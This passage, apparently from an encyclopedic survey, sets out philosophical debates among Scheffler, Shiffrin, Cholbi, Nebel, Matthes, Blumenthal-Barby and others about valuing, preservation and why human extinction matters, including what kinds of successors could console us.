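Cholbi asks whether people must be conservatives about value to hope that humanity will last. He imagines people who think only experiences are good or bad and who judge actions by their consequences. They have no general wish to preserve what they value, and they do not care about having a place in the social world after they die. Cholbi argues that they would still have reasons at least as strong as Scheffler's for wanting humanity to survive, because a longer human future may contain more of whatever is good.

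Cholbi questions the "conceptual connection" that Scheffler came close to asserting between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it. If there were such a connection, anyone who understood the claim would see that it was true. But a person who says "I value this, but I don't want to preserve it" doesn't seem confused about what valuing is. Cholbi also points out that childhood may be a valuable stage of life, though it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever. Shiffrin's examples of conversations and performances are similar.

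Cholbi thinks the reverse claim, that wanting to preserve a thing implies valuing it, is more secure. A consequentialist can accept it, since preserving good things is one way to have more good in the world. But the claim is doubtful if "valuing" has Scheffler's demanding sense. Nebel says he does not value opera or Slavic literature but has some reason to preserve them. Someone who acted on that reason would believe opera valuable and want it to survive, but would not care as opera lovers do about how it fared.

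Cholbi's alternative to conservatism also differs from Shiffrin's. He describes an outlook on which every moment is an equally important opportunity to realise something valuable, which is hard to reconcile with Shiffrin's contrast between the empty past and an empty future. Cholbi could reply that he is describing what people have reason to hope for, and that nobody can hope to fill the past. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't explain why an empty future dismays us more than the empty past does.

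He accepts that the consequentialist's reason for wanting humanity to survive depends on what the future would be like. If later generations would have lives barely worth living, their misery would count against bringing them into existence. Consequentialism also seems to give no special weight to being human, since another species with equally good experiences would add just as much value.

Cholbi writes in a footnote that, in his reply to Shiffrin, Scheffler "seems to backtrack" on how fundamental conservatism is to our reactions to human extinction. If this reading is right, Scheffler conceded something to Shiffrin in 2013. But he did not abandon conservatism, which became central to his next book.

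### Scheffler's later defence of conservatism

In 2015 Scheffler gave three lectures at Oxford based on draft material for *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). He argued that concern for the future need not rest on population ethics, which tries to rank possible futures by how many people would live in them and how well. Scheffler doubts that even a correct ranking would explain why anyone should care which future ranked highest. He instead offers reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity, and argues that they all depend on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value.

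He defends that disposition by arguing that to value something is to be attached to it, and that attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody can be acquainted, in the relevant way, with something that has never existed. For the same reason, people cannot be attached to friends they have yet to make. Someone who values an antique rug that has been in the family for generations has reasons to look after it that do not apply to other antique rugs.

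This gives existing things some priority over possible replacements. Scheffler denies that this priority is irrational. He cannot see what the alternative would be, since we could not be as attached to the great novels of the next century as we are to those we have read. He allows that other reasons can outweigh our reasons to preserve things, and that we can often create something new without neglecting what we already value.

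Scheffler bases concern for people who do not exist yet on a bias towards things that do, an idea he calls "only superficially paradoxical." Humanity already exists, as do music, science and many other activities we value. They can continue only if there are people to continue them, so our attachment to them gives us a reason to want future generations to survive and flourish.

Shiffrin had objected that some valuable things ought to end. In the lectures Scheffler says only that "in most cases" we will have reasons to care for and preserve what we value, which allows exceptions but does not explain them. Nebel suggests an explanation on Scheffler's behalf. The reasons we see for acting depend on how we value a thing, and we may value a chalk drawing on a pavement partly because it will not last. We might be sorry when the rain washes it away, but we need not see any reason to make it permanent.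 The same could be true of a concert. This would answer Shiffrin's objection, but the wish to preserve would then depend on what we value and why, so it would no longer be a standard part of valuing.

Scheffler has a better answer to Shiffrin's other point, that losing old values to new ones for good reasons is not dispiriting in the way doomsday is. He describes human beings as an essentially creative species, always developing new ways of living and "new dimensions of value." So wanting humanity to continue means wanting this unpredictable activity to continue, even if it replaces some of what we love. He can now explain why descendants who outgrew the novel would dismay us much less than extinction would.

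This brings him close to Shiffrin, because what he most wants to preserve now includes people's ability to discover and revise their values. He could say that this ability is another existing thing we are attached to. If so, preserving valuing is one way of preserving something valued, and the choice in the title of Shiffrin's commentary is less stark than it looks. They would still explain our concern differently. Someone with no attachment to humanity or its activities would lack Scheffler's reasons for minding if they ended, but could still agree with Shiffrin that valuable things should not disappear for no reason.

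The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a related doubt in a critical review of the book. Greaves thinks Scheffler's reasons of love and value may amount to no more than our already caring about future generations. If they are moral reasons, Greaves argues, they rest on the broadly utilitarian point that the lives of future people matter anyway.

### When a valuable thing should end

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had defended a different conservatism, which does not depend on anyone's attachments. He argued that we have reason to keep an existing thing that is valuable in itself even if we could replace it with something slightly better. On his view, someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly finer one treats the first statue as valuable only for the beauty it contains.

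Shiffrin could agree with Cohen about the statue. Her examples concern how long a thing should last, regardless of what comes after it. When an audience wants a symphony to end, it is not because a better one is waiting. Cohen made an exception for bonfires and shooting stars because it is in their nature to change and disappear.

Nebel is dissatisfied with Shiffrin's explanation that prolonging such things endlessly would destroy them or reduce their value. He argues that if we let something end because keeping it would reduce its value, we seem to care more about the value than about the thing, which is the mistake Cohen saw in replacing the statue. He adds that we would have no conservative reason to keep a pavement drawing for ever even if it lost none of its value.

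Nebel proposes that we have a reason to keep something going if it is worth caring about for its own sake and would be better off lasting. Stopping a performance halfway through a song would be bad for the performance, but continuing after the song's proper end would do it no good. This gives conservatives a standard they lacked for saying that something has ended too soon. It also explains part of what is wrong with doomsday, which would interrupt countless projects and conversations.

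The proposal requires us to accept that things can go well or badly for a performance or a drawing. Nebel is inclined to accept this but does not insist on it. He also has more difficulty accounting for reasoned change than for the end of a concert. Novel-writing, unlike a concert, has no proper end, so it would presumably be bad for the practice if our descendants gave it up for other pursuits. Nebel could say that their reasons outweighed this loss, but he would need an account of when such reasons are good enough.

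### Whether anyone can still engage with what we leave

Matthes addresses both questions together in his dissertation, finished in 2013, which responds to a 2007 article by Scheffler. Scheffler wrote in that article that any gap between valuing a thing and wanting to conserve it "is not a very large one." Matthes thinks the gap is significant because, in his view, we have reason to preserve things only for the sake of engaging with them.

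Matthes imagines a person who locks the *Mona Lisa* in a lightless vault three miles underground, where robots restore its colours and keep the humidity perfect but no one will ever see it. He denies that this would show respect for the painting, because respect has to take account of what makes it worth looking at. He has a similar complaint about the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which kept more than 90 per cent of its holdings in storage.

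Practices depend on engagement even more directly. The tango exists only if someone dances it, whereas a book still exists when nobody is reading it. People therefore cannot preserve the dance without taking part in it, so preserving the valued and preserving valuing nearly coincide. They can still differ because people can engage with something they do not value. Matthes mentions a child who slogs through piano lessons and only later comes to value playing.

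Those who engage with what we leave behind need not be human. Matthes thinks a beaver can engage with the value of its dam by using it, although it cannot recognise that the dam is valuable. We might therefore have reason to preserve the earth for other animals after our extinction, but no reason to preserve a copy of *Ulysses* that none of them could read. Matthes's view requires much less of our successors than Shiffrin's example does. If beavers but no people were to survive us, we would have a reason to keep the rivers clean, even though no one left could act on reasons in Shiffrin's sense.

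### Successors who recognise us and share our values

In "The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values," a blog post on Scheffler's book, the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby asks how far from humanity enhancement could take us while letting us "still be consoled" by a collective afterlife. She notes that Scheffler did not think caregiver robots would be enough. In his lectures, however, those robots look after the last human beings in their old age, so his doubt about them does not show that he would reject artificial beings as successors.

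In a later paper, Blumenthal-Barby argues that Scheffler is partly right about the collective afterlife but mistaken about why it matters most. She thinks it matters mainly because it helps us come to terms with death and see our lives as meaningful, and less because other things would lose their value without it. She sets two conditions on those who come after us. They must recognise our existence, reasons, values and contributions, and they must value things similar to those we value. She argues that they need not be human. The abstract presents the paper as a response to Scheffler and does not mention Shiffrin.

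Her first condition resembles Shiffrin's description of a species that appreciates what we valued and why. Her second condition is stricter, as we can see by applying both views to some possible successors.

| Who comes after us | On Shiffrin's view | On Blumenthal-Barby's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhumans who understand our values and share many of them | Less troubling than doomsday | Enough |
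| Nonhumans who understand our values but have very different ones | Less troubling than doomsday | Not enough |
| Nonhumans with similar values who never learn of us | Valuing continues, but nobody considers what to keep of ours | Not enough |
| Humans with different values who have lost all knowledge of us | Valuing continues, but nobody considers what to keep of ours | Not enough |

The last row shows that Blumenthal-Barby's conditions can exclude some human beings while admitting members of another species. How strict the conditions are depends on how similar the values must be. If our successors only have to care about broad goods such as friendship, beauty and knowledge, many rational species might qualify, and her view would be close to Shiffrin's. If they have to care about novels and opera, our own descendants could fail to qualify because they changed their minds for good reasons,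 which seems too demanding.

The recognition condition needs a similar limit. Human descendants will forget nearly all of us as individuals within a few generations, and most people do not think this makes their lives meaningless. A more plausible condition is that our successors know we existed as a people and understand what we contributed. Some people may not need even this. A cancer researcher can find her work meaningful because it will cure people, whether or not they know where the cure came from.

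The two philosophers are also explaining different things, which may account for the stricter conditions. Someone who wants to see their own life as meaningful has a reason to care whether those who inherit their work will understand them, but a person appalled that nobody will value anything can take comfort in successors with quite different interests.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) is a commentary on a proposal to create AI successors in case humanity dies out. It adds the condition that the successors be conscious, arguing that unconscious ones might have little value. It does not refer to Scheffler or Shiffrin.

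Scheffler's more recent work focuses on human survival. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (Scheffler 2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, he argues that our attitudes to future generations reflect an underappreciated "historicist sensibility." He doubts that a sense of moral obligation alone will make people deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, and hopes that our other reasons for caring about our successors will help.

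How strongly those reasons motivate people may depend on what they hope to preserve. Those who mainly want their own music and institutions to last might do less for descendants who are likely to abandon them. People who care more about valuing itself would not have that reason to do less.
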